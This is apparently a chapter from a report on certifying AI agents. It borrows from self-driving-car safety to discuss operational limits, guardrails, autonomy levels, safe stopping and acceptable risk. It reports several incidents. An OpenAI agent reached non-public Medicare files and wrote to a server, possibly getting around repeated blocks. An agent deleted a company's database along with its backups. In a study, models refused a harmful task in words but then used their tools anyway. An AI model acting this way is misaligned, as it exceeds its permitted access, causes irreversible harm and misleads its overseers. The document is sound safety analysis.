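An ODD gives little protection if a system can leave it without anyone noticing. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agent could reach public and non-public files and write files to an internal server. OpenAI learned of this only in August, when it reviewed cases of unexpected behaviour by its models during training and evaluation. It informed the Australian government on 10 September. OpenAI said the information consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither the company nor the government had found evidence of access to personal records.

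People disagree about how the agent got in. The Australian prime minister said it had found a way around blocks that repeatedly stopped its requests. Recorded Future News reviewed archived versions of the website and found that its code directed visitors to an access point that required no login, so the agent may simply have followed the code (Martin, 2026, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*). Neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's activity logs, which could settle the question.

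Either way, OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", so the agent had gone beyond the purpose of its work, whatever formal limits applied to it. By the prime minister's account, the agent failed to respect a visible boundary, and a simple program could have counted the refusals and stopped it after the third. If the archived code is more accurate, the agent could not see the boundary. A careful human visitor might then have made the same mistake, though probably without writing files to the server.

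An agent's ODD therefore cannot depend on other people to mark its limits. Roads have signs and barriers at many of their boundaries, but a badly configured website may present private files the same way as public ones. The developer has to set the limits within its own system, for example with a list of addresses the agent may contact and a ban on writing to any outside server. If the Medicare site had not been on such a list, the harness would have blocked the first request and recorded the attempt in June. If it had been on the list, the ban on writing would still have protected the internal server.

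## Open-ended tasks: certifying a system whose job is set after release

A list of permitted addresses limits where an agent can go, but the user still decides what it does there. Self-driving cars do not have this problem, because every journey is the same kind of task. The scope clause of UL 4600 relies on this when it assumes a well-defined start and end. Trips to the airport and the dentist need the same abilities and carry the same hazards, so one safety case can cover both.

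Suppose the general assistant runs in a fully bounded environment, with one email account, one bank account and ten websites that contain no hidden text. Its owner asks it to sort out his subscriptions. The developer did not know about this goal when it released the assistant, and did not list the ways to achieve it. The assistant could cancel subscriptions on the companies' websites, write to the companies, or stop the payments at the bank, which might leave the owner owing money under a contract that is still running. People may also disagree about whether it succeeded. If it cancels a newspaper that the owner never opens but his wife reads every day, the log will still record the task as completed. Success is easier to judge for a self-driving car, because a passenger who asked for the airport can look out of the window to see whether the car has arrived.

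### Counting the possibilities

An agent that makes 10 tool calls, choosing from 20 tools each time, can produce 20¹⁰ different sequences, or about 10 trillion. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take more than 300 years. This count also leaves out the inputs to each call, which for an email tool can be any text.

Such counts also overstate the problem. Engineers test cars even though a car that chooses among 20 steering angles ten times a second has about 10 trillion possible sequences for every second of driving. Most sequences of tool calls are pointless, and many of the others lead to the same result as one another. If only one tool can move money, a limit on that tool covers every sequence that includes it.

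The more important difference is that two similar sequences of steering angles take a car to nearly the same place, so testing one is informative about the other, whereas similar sequences of tool calls can have very different results. Replacing "save draft" with "send" changes one step in ten and may send a private letter to a stranger. The count therefore rules out certifying an agent by trying everything it could do, but it does not show that certification is impossible.

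### The argument from open-ended tasks

The case against certifying general-purpose agents before release has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety case shows that a system is safe for a given application.
2. The user of a general-purpose agent chooses the application after release.
3. The hazards depend on the application.
4. No safety case written before release can therefore cover every application.

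Hazards clearly depend on the application. With the same tools, the assistant could lose a deposit while booking a holiday or disclose a medical history while filling in an insurance form.

Engineers also normally write safety cases for products with a job, not for the technology inside them. They would write one for a nuclear power station, for example, but not for nuclear fission. A language model is a technology in this sense, and the airline agent is a product. The general assistant is hard to classify because its developer sells it as a product but leaves its job open. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) observes that most safety testing evaluates the underlying models, although the instructions, data sources and guardrails that a company adds significantly affect the safety of the finished application.

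Buhl and colleagues count open-ended use by many people as an operational context, so they do not require a "given application" to be a particular use. Their sketch, which argues that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, covers every task, but only for events that kill at least 1,000 people. The same reasoning does not work for ordinary losses. A developer can plausibly write a safety case for all tasks and a few hazards, or for a few tasks and all the hazards anyone can identify. The argument above succeeds against a safety case that claims to cover all tasks and all identifiable hazards.

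*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent that can write and run any program will run a dangerous one. The proof uses an agent that first runs a harmless program *p* and then, if *p* finishes, runs a dangerous program *q*. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires predicting whether *p* finishes, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no algorithm can do that for every program. If memory and running time are limited, as on any real computer, prediction is possible in principle. But it is still PSPACE-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

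This result is only a limited obstacle to certification. It rules out a method that works for every agent, but a certifier can reject any agent it cannot analyse. The proof also applies only to agents that write their own programs. The airline agent can only choose among six tools, and engineers can read the code of all six in advance. The coding agent does write programs, so a guard that tries to recognise dangerous ones will either miss some or block harmless ones. The company does better to limit what any program can do, for instance with a read-only password.

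### Restricting the permitted uses

One way around the argument is to release a general-purpose agent only for stated uses, which makes it domain-specific. Khlaaf's separate assessment of each application tends to lead to this approach. How much safer this makes the agent is partly an empirical question, and *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence in three connected studies.

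Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the safety and security of agents, 55 for general-purpose agents and 25 for domain-specific ones. In 49 benchmarks the designers stated no rules for the agent, and in another 19 they gave only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the terms. Only five had agent-wide rules that someone could check against a record of the agent's actions, and all five were for domain-specific agents. One such rule is that an airline agent may not cancel a booking if the passenger has already flown part of it. Hong and colleagues explain that a fixed job and a short list of tools make it feasible to write such rules in advance.

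They then examined how many rules ordinary program code could enforce without a language model's judgement. They call such code symbolic guardrails, and it serves the same purpose as the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby propose. The rules came from benchmarks for an airline agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. The medical benchmark had no rules, so the researchers generated some with language models, partly through an automated hazard analysis. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74 percent. Simple measures, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it, were enough for 88 of the 93.

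Finally, they ran agents on the three benchmarks with and without the guardrails. The agents had the full list of rules in their instructions either way.

| Test | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
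| Car assistant, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, 50 tasks with a manipulative user | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

With guardrails, no run broke an enforceable rule, because the guardrails reject any call that would break one. The agents also did not complete fewer tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and can then try something safer. The improvements on the airline tasks are too small to be statistically reliable, but the improvement for the car assistant is clear. Newer models probably break fewer rules than GPT-5 did, but the guardrails' guarantee does not depend on the model.

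The medical test also measured the effect of narrowing the agent's tools. One version of the agent had two general tools for composing its own web requests, and another had eight tools for specific purposes. Without added guardrails, the specific tools reduced the share of runs that broke a rule from 39 to 23 percent, and from 78 to 62 percent with a manipulative user. They also reduced the share of completed tasks from 64 to 59 percent.

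Code could not enforce the remaining quarter of the rules. One of them forbids the airline agent to give information that didn't come from the user or its tools. An agent breaks this rule when it promises a passenger a refund that does not exist. Developers can make some rules enforceable by rewording them. No program can reliably judge whether a passenger has "explicitly" asked for compensation, but a program can block the compensation tool until the passenger types the word "compensation". The reworded rule would be precise but unfair to passengers who write "money back" instead.

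Hong and colleagues count coding agents with a command line as general-purpose, so the coding agent would not get these benefits unless the company removed its command line. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) describes a less drastic option, a "scoped" audit, in which the agent stays general but the certificate covers only part of what it does. The auditor identifies the steps, from one state of the world to another, on which the agent should be reliable. This requires knowing how likely each action is to produce each result. An airline could perhaps work out these probabilities for its booking system, but nobody could do so for the open web.

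*Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that the law will hold domain-specific agents to a higher standard than general-purpose agents doing the same work. Well-resourced companies might then leave domain-specific agents to others, whose products could be less safe. A certification scheme would create the same incentive if it required a full safety case for the airline agent but exempted the general assistant because nobody can write one for it.

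### Arguing over kinds of action

A developer can also leave the tasks open and base the safety case on actions instead. Users may invent millions of tasks for the general assistant, but most of the serious losses would come from a few kinds of action, such as deleting, paying, publishing and granting access. The safety case could have a branch for each kind, as in this invented example.

| Kind of action | Claim that holds for any task | What enforces it | What can still go wrong |
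|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | The user can restore anything for 30 days | The storage service keeps copies | Nobody notices the loss for two months |
| Pay | At most $100 a day leaves the account without approval | The bank's payment limit | The assistant buys the wrong thing for $90 |
| Publish or send | Nothing goes to a new recipient without approval | A check in the email service | A private file goes to a known contact |
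| Grant access | The assistant cannot change permissions | The operating system | The user approves a request without reading it |

This approach avoids the count of 10 trillion sequences because each claim holds regardless of what the assistant did earlier. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a plan for agents in kidney care, proposes something similar. It divides actions into those an agent may take automatically (such as monitoring laboratory values), those a clinician must confirm, and those the agent must pass to a person. However, the thresholds between these groups are meant to be task-specific. *Delegation Rights* (2026), on agents that use a person's online accounts, would have certifiers check that an agent stays within what the user authorised, does not overload the website, and leaves a record that others can review. It too concludes that certification should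 be task-specific.

The task is hard to eliminate because the same action can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. Sending a payslip to a mortgage broker is normal, but sending it to a colleague is a breach of privacy, even if both are existing contacts. Individually acceptable actions can also add up to harm. In experiments that Franco and Gershenson cite, language models refused 88 to 96 percent of harmful tasks presented whole, but only 6 to 17 percent when the tasks were split into harmless-looking parts, each given to a separate session. For clinical agents that manage a patient over a long period, *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* calls for safety assessments that address cumulative consequences. Five dose increases might each be within the permitted limit but together amount to an overdose. A harness can keep running totals,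 but only of quantities that someone has chosen to track.

For a general-purpose agent, the strongest claim a developer can currently support is probably that some losses will stay within a limit whatever the task. This does not show that the agent performs those tasks properly.

### Making the deployer write the safety case

Perhaps the company that deploys an agent should write the safety case, since it knows the application. This would answer the objection that an agent's tasks are open-ended, because the deployer chooses the use before writing the case. Goh and colleagues show that testing particular applications is practical. They listed the risks for particular applications and piloted their method on several within their own organisation.

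Medicine gives a reason not to rely on the developer's evidence alone. Alon Bergman, a health policy researcher, told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that hospitals should test AI tools on their own patients. He cited a widely used sepsis-prediction program whose vendor had reported good performance, which did not guarantee good results elsewhere. In his view, governments that review AI models are looking in the wrong place because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer".

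This works well for the airline agent and reasonably well for the coding agent, where the employer controls the systems the agent can reach. It fails for the general assistant, because a private individual chooses how to use it. He would have to write a safety case before asking for help with his subscriptions, and another before asking it to compare washing machines. He also has no access to test results for the model. If the developer could pass the duty on to him, nobody would carry it out.

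### Licensing agents as people are licensed

Authorities license doctors by examining them, without listing in advance every patient they will treat. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes the same approach for medical AI. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. The paper argues that generative models strain this system because people can apply them across many fields.

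Under their proposal, as Penn LDI summarises it, an AI system would take the equivalent of national board examinations and then spend a supervised period in an accredited health system, much like a residency. A licence would list its approved functions, the patients it may serve and its degree of autonomy. Each hospital could grant narrower privileges and withdraw them. The system would retake updated tests every year, and a digital licensing board could put it on probation or suspend it. Bergman and two colleagues have proposed a similar scheme in which the system would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the American medical licensing examination.

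*Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. That trust is useful only if the exam is good evidence of safety. A human exam can be short because examiners take so much for granted about people. A blog post, *a driver test for self driving cars* (2016), points out that a 12-year-old who drives brilliantly still gets no licence. The minimum age stands in for a maturity that the driving test does not measure, and a newly designed machine has no comparable evidence of maturity. A medical exam similarly need not test whether a doctor would email patient records to a stranger after reading an instruction to do so on a web page.

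Experimental evidence also suggests that safe behaviour carries over to new tasks less well than ability does. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained a small language model to handle customer records by imitating a more capable teacher model. In one version the teacher followed safety rules, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and in the other it ignored them. With the safe teacher, the small model's imitation error rose from 16.5 on the training tasks to 25.9 on new ones. With the unsafe teacher, it rose only from 15.8 to 16.9. The gap was much larger in an experiment with a simulated drone.

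Slutzky and colleagues think the cause lies partly in safety itself, because how to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than how to do it at all. They prove, for a simple class of control problems and under technical conditions, that a small change in the task can require a far larger change in the best controller when safety matters than when it does not. Their experiment is limited, since the student model had only one billion parameters and learned only by imitation, and the error measures distance from the teacher rather than harm. Even so, the results suggest that an exam on sample tasks may reveal more about an agent's competence at other tasks than about its safety in them.

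The licensing proposals do not cover open-ended work. Bergman's licence would be for a defined scope in one setting. For example, a system might be allowed to take medical histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe. The licence would expire after a year or two unless renewed. IDA, an American defence research institute, describes "evidence-based licensure", in which an authority permits use only within the parameters that tests have covered. It compares this to a car's roadworthiness certificate, which does not extend to off-road military operations.

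The best-known real example, an AI chatbot that renews prescriptions in Utah, is narrower still. Utah was the first American state to allow this without a doctor, and by July 2026 its own medical board wanted the pilot stopped (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah had waived the rules that forbid AI programs to handle prescriptions. By October there were pilots with four companies (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Licensing thus still relies on restricting the permitted uses, but it adds a procedure for widening them as an agent builds up a record.

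### Certificates for levels of autonomy

A certifier could also ignore the task and certify how much an agent does without its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is the most complete proposal of this kind. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role. The last column applies these levels to the owner who wants his subscriptions sorted out.

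| Level | User's role | How the general assistant would handle the subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner does the work, and the assistant explains a contract when he asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the owner can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The assistant plans and does the work, and asks which subscriptions he values |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant asks only when it needs a password or is about to do something consequential |
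| 5 | Observer | The assistant finishes alone, and the owner can only read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent can do. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can have high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

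An autonomy certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent to an outside body, with an "autonomy case" structured like a safety case, in which the developer argues that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to repeat the procedure, though a minor update might go through faster.

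Feng and colleagues propose measuring the level with an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark and first lets the agent attempt the tasks alone. If it passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, the tester repeats the tasks with the kind of help an approver would give, then with a consultant's help, and so on until the agent passes. The tester then assigns the level that matches the least help the agent needed to pass.

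This test is flawed because an agent working alone can fail for two reasons. It may have stopped to wait for an answer, as a low-autonomy agent should, or it may have continued without asking and made mistakes. An incompetent agent that never asks for help could therefore receive a low autonomy level and seem safer than it is. A certifier would also need to count how often the agent acted without asking when it should have asked.

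*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy and offers its own scale, which begins with systems able to carry out a single automated task. A later survey, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), describes the top of that scale as performing all tasks without oversight. The scale therefore combines the range of tasks with the lack of supervision. Feng's scale keeps the two separate, which is clearer, but a level 4 certificate could then belong to either the airline agent or the general assistant.

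*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists two practical questions as open: how people can verify that a certificate belongs to the agent they are dealing with, and when to revoke it. The coding agent can install a new tool mid-task, and under a strict reading of Feng's rule, that could immediately end its certificate.

The certificate suits open-ended tasks mainly because a promise to ask first does not need to name the task. It also covers human supervision, which UL 4600 leaves out. But it certifies a level of autonomy, not safety, and at level 4 its value depends on the agent recognising which actions are consequential. An assistant may treat cancelling a phone contract as routine when doing so could lose the owner his number. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent should recognise such actions and how to stop users from approving everything unread. The developer can reduce the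 first problem by using the list of actions from an action-based safety case. If the harness requires approval for every payment, deletion, cancellation and message to a new recipient, the certifier can check that rule in the code, and the model no longer has to judge which of those actions matter.

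## Stopping safely: the minimal risk condition

When a harness blocks an action or waits for approval, it stops the agent partway through its task. Whether the stop is safe depends on what the agent has already done. A driverless car that cannot finish its journey poses the same problem. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state the car should reach.

### How a driverless car stops

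The term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Fallback is the response that brings the car to that condition. It is needed when a failure prevents the car from driving reliably, or when the car leaves its operational design domain. In less automated cars a person can take over, but a driverless car has to perform the fallback itself.

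If one of a robotaxi's computers fails, a backup computer can take over, switch on the hazard lights, steer to the shoulder, park and call for help. If the whole driving system fails, a separate function of the vehicle brakes to a stop in the car's current path. SAE calls the first response fallback and the second a failure mitigation strategy. It also treats driving and fallback as distinct abilities, so a car that drives well may still be bad at stopping safely after a failure.

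A minimal risk condition does not have to carry the lowest possible risk, and even a stop in a traffic lane can qualify. A 2022 blog post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society points out that if the condition is whatever stop a system can manage, every system that stops achieves it. The post therefore distinguishes the "attainable" condition from the "expected" one. A car that loses its sensors when it hits a deer may be able to stop only in its lane. If the rest of the car works and the shoulder is free, the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, and the driving system has failed even if a stop in the lane was the best it could achieve. If the driveshaft breaks instead, no driving system could reach the shoulder, so the expected condition is a stop in the lane.

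### When stopping causes harm

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses two investigation reports to reconstruct what happened next. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, and dragged her 20 feet. It could have continued for up to 100 feet, but its software detected a slipping wheel and ended the manoeuvre. The software still had not detected the person underneath. Remote staff connected within five seconds, when the car was already moving.

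The investigators found no hardware or software failure. The car had misclassified the crash as a side impact and responded incorrectly. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which covered 950 vehicles, the updated software would have kept the car still. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote help after any collision. He also suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to move because people had criticised earlier robotaxis for stopping and blocking traffic.

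That criticism was reasonable too, since stationary robotaxis had delayed San Francisco's emergency crews. In July 2026 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a functional insufficiency, the term used in ISO 21448, and rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare. It told developers to focus on a fix immediately and said it would meet them by the end of the month to hear their solutions, but it set no deadline for completing the fix.

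A stop that is harmless for one car can also become dangerous when many cars make it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the waiting cars added to the congestion. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Koopman told Newsday that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure" because the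 company could not help so many cars at once.

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis froze in Wuhan, China, some of them on elevated roads. Passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police suspected a system failure and said nobody was injured, although Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but according to The Republic nobody came.

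### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

A harness can easily stop an agent's loop by no longer running its tools, much as a car can brake in its lane. Whether stopping this way leaves things in an acceptable state depends mainly on whether someone can undo the agent's last few actions.

An action is reversible if a later action can restore the earlier state, as changing a file's name back does after a rename. It is compensable if nothing can restore the earlier state but a later action can make up for most of the loss, as a refund does for a mistaken payment. It is irreversible if neither is possible, as when an agent emails a medical history to a stranger.

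An action can move from one class to another. If the airline agent cancels the wrong booking, it can restore it as long as the seat is free. Once another passenger has bought the seat, the airline can only offer a different flight and perhaps some money. If the passenger misses a funeral, no payment makes up for it. A fixed list of "reversible tools" would therefore be unreliable, and the harness should check before each action that it can still be undone.

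### Two tasks that stop halfway

Suppose a company gives the coding agent temporary permission to run a migration, moving 100,000 customer records from an old database table to a new one. The agent copies each record to the new table and deletes it from the old one before going on to the next. The harness halts the agent after 60,000 records. The website still reads the old table, so 60,000 customers can no longer log in.

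In the other case, the owner of the general assistant has ordered a washing machine and then finds a cheaper one elsewhere. With his approval, the assistant pays the cheaper shop by bank transfer. It halts before cancelling the original order, which will ship at 5 p.m.

The harness can respond in four ways in each case. "Finish the current step" means the agent continues until it can stop without leaving something half done.

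| Response | Nearest equivalent in a car | Half-finished migration | Payment sent, original order still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop in the lane | 60,000 customers stay locked out | The original shop dispatches an unwanted machine |
| Undo | None | Copy the 60,000 records back, if the copies are sound | Ask the cheaper shop for a refund, which may take days |
| Hand over to a person | Ask remote staff for help | A programmer first has to work out which records have moved | Works if the owner reads the message before 5 p.m. |
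| Finish the current step | Pull over | Move the other 40,000 records and switch the website to the new table | Cancel the original order |

The right response depends on why the agent stopped. Finishing looks best for the washing machine, since it takes only one action, unless the harness halted the assistant because the cheaper shop appeared to be fraudulent. In that case, cancelling the original order would leave the owner with neither a machine nor his money. Likewise, if the harness halted the migration because the copies were corrupt, finishing would corrupt the remaining records. The Cruise car shows what can happen when a system gets the reason wrong. If the reason is unclear, pausing is usually better, provided that the paused state is tolerable.

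Whether a stop is tolerable depends on decisions made before the task began. The agent could copy all 100,000 records to a new table, check the copies, switch the website to the new table and delete the old one a week later. The harness could then stop the agent at almost any moment before the deletion, and customers would still have a complete table to log in with. During that week the website would have to write every change to both tables, or switching back to the old one would lose the newest data. For a small migration, the agent can use a database transaction, which makes all the changes or none of them, but on a large table a transaction may lock customers out while it runs.

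Reordering the steps also helps with the washing machine. If the assistant cancels the original purchase before paying the cheaper shop, a stop between the two steps leaves the owner with his money and no machine. He may be annoyed, especially if the cheaper machine sells out, but he can decide what to do next.

The developer has to prepare for a stop before anything goes wrong, because a harness cannot restore a record that nobody copied. A safety case for an agent should therefore state, for each task with several steps, what a stop after each step would leave behind and which response the harness would use. The developer of the airline agent can do this because its six tools allow few sequences that matter. The developer of the general assistant does not know the tasks in advance. That developer could require the assistant to submit a plan that puts irreversible actions last, but the language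 model would write the plan and might misjudge which actions are irreversible.

The Stanford distinction would be useful here too. If any halt counted as a safe stop, every agent would pass, because every harness can halt its agent. A standard could instead require an agent to leave its work in the state that a competent person with the same permissions and tools would have left. The agent that moves records one at a time would fail that test, even if its harness halted it perfectly.

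### Whether agents have it easier than cars

An agent is easier to stop than a car in several ways. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers about 14 metres every second, so its software has to choose a response at once. An agent can often wait an hour between steps for a person's decision without anything getting worse. The Cruise car would have needed only a short wait. If an agent deletes records, the company can restore them from backups, but an injury to a pedestrian cannot be undone. Programmers can also have the agent rehearse the whole migration on a copy of the database, which a car cannot do at a junction with the same pedestrians in it.

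These advantages are weaker when an action affects other people. Restoring a backup recovers the company's own database, but it doesn't recall an email or get a payment back from a shop. Restoring last night's copy also erases every order customers have placed since. The backup also has to survive, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database deleted the backups too.

A stopped agent is also much harder to notice than a stopped car. After the Cruise crash, a bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that the company or its contractors had done so. No bystander will see a migration halt on a Friday evening, so unless the harness alerts someone, the first sign of trouble may be complaints from customers who cannot log in.

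Many copies of an agent may also halt at once because they depend on the same language model. Imagine that the model becomes unavailable during 2,000 of the airline agent's conversations and the harness transfers them all to 40 employees, who need six minutes for each. The last passenger would wait about five hours. Handing over to a person is safe only if enough people are available, so the airline's safety case should state how many transfers the staff can handle at once. Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote operators it has per car, according to SFCTA. The airline could reduce urgent transfers by sending employees the half-changed bookings first and asking the other passengers to return later.

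Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different actions. An agent can stop much more safely than any car when it works inside systems that the developer controls, such as a private copy of the code. The general assistant works mostly outside such systems, where an agent may have no safe way to stop after its first irreversible action.

### A separate layer that can abort a run

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) proposes a supervisory layer that can end an agent's run without the model's cooperation. The layer sits between the model and the tools. Before each tool call, it checks whether the call contradicts a safety limit the agent has already declared. It also keeps its own record of what the tools have done, to detect when the agent is repeating itself without making progress. If it finds either problem, it aborts the run.

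The proposal came out of an experiment with seven language models, none newer than 2024, on four tasks of at most ten turns. One task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". When the models weren't prompted to reflect first, six refused in words, but four of those six then used their tools anyway, which Yu and colleagues call safety drift. The scoring counted any tool call as a violation, even reading the file, though at least one model went on to write code that would remove the record. On a legitimate task, one model kept recalculating an average it had already found.

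Yu and colleagues have not deployed the layer. They replayed its detection logic on the recorded cases of safety drift, and it flagged the unsafe call in every case before the agent changed anything. This is modest evidence, because there were few runs and the detection logic came from the same software that had scored them. The abstract also reports no false positives on benign cases, but the paper gives no figures for this and included only one benign task. False positives matter because a layer that often aborted legitimate work would itself leave migrations half-finished.

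The design borrows from the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller can override a more capable but unverified one. In an aircraft or a car, such a controller keeps steering after it takes over. The proposed layer only terminates the run, so it is more like the separate braking function that stops a car in its path. Terminating the run is enough when the agent has changed nothing yet, as in the replayed cases. If the layer aborted the migration at record 60,000, customers would stay locked out until someone copied the records back. To restore the records itself, the layer would need a list of those moved, a tested program for copying them back, and permission to run it.

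## Acceptable risk and the evidence needed to show it

Yu and colleagues tested their supervisory layer on a small number of recorded runs, too few to show how often it would fail in service. The number of runs needed depends on how much risk is acceptable, and the car industry uses more than one criterion for that.

### Three definitions of acceptable risk

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. The definition sets no numerical limit because it refers to what society finds unacceptable. Regulators have partly filled this gap by using human driving performance as the baseline. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving both combine this baseline with the ISO definition. Only the EU text ties the comparison to the car's operational design domain.

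Under the criterion of positive risk balance, a self-driving car is acceptably safe if it causes no more harm than human drivers would, and preferably less. A German government ethics commission proposed this in 2017. The criterion has since guided the German car industry in particular, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024).

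UL 4600 looks at the total risk of the item, preferably added up over all hazards, and leaves the limit to the safety case.

The definitions can disagree. A hypothetical car might have 200 hazards, each of which causes one death per 10 billion miles. An engineer who considered them one at a time might find every risk reasonable, but adding them up gives one death per 50 million miles. That is worse than the American average of about one per 74 million that Koopman and Widen give, so the car lacks a positive risk balance. Another car might cause one death per 500 million miles, always by rolling through a stop sign. It would easily have a positive risk balance, but many people would still call the risk unreasonable.

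### Objections to a net comparison

Koopman and Widen consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. One difficulty is finding a fair human baseline. A new robotaxi on empty city streets in good weather will look impressive compared with the average for American drivers, which includes older cars, country roads, snow and drunk driving. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. A difference that large could completely hide the software's effect on safety.

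In this comparison, driving software can also get credit for safety that comes from other equipment. Suppose a company fits automatic emergency braking to its whole fleet, while most human-driven cars lack it. The fleet may have fewer deaths than average even if its software drives worse than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis that estimated an 11 percent higher crash rate with one automation feature on than with it off.

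A net figure also does not show who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. In Wiesbrock's example, a train is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million dark-skinned people. If the two groups are equally common, the average miss rate is almost exactly at the limit, although the rate is 200 times higher for dark-skinned people.

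Defenders of the net comparison can reply that more people die when a safer technology is delayed. Koopman and Widen would keep the comparison as one of several constraints, along with limits on particular patterns of harm and a duty to obey traffic law. This is a reasonable answer, but each added constraint needs its own evidence, and there is little data on small groups. The airline agent would need at least one such constraint, to protect passengers who write in a second language.

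### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

ISO 21448 separates the acceptable level of risk from the evidence that a system meets it. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) quotes the definitions: an acceptance criterion represents "the absence of an unreasonable level of risk", and a validation target is a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". For example, the criterion might be a maximum number of collisions per kilometre, and the target might then be the distance a test fleet must drive without an incident.

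The standard lists several ways to justify a criterion. The manufacturer can reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, be at least as safe as an existing system, show a positive risk balance, or keep the added risk small compared with the lowest death rate that people already face.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through an example from the standard's annex about an automatic emergency brake that sometimes activates for no reason. It must not do this more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If drivers in one country covered 500 billion kilometres a year and had 250,000 such collisions (invented figures), the brake could activate falsely at most once per 2 million kilometres.

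This limit is stricter than it needs to be, because most false braking hurts nobody. The annex therefore divides the accepted rate of harm, *A*, by the chance that false braking leads to harm:

*R* = *A* / (*P*(exposed) × *P*(not controlled) × *P*(severe))

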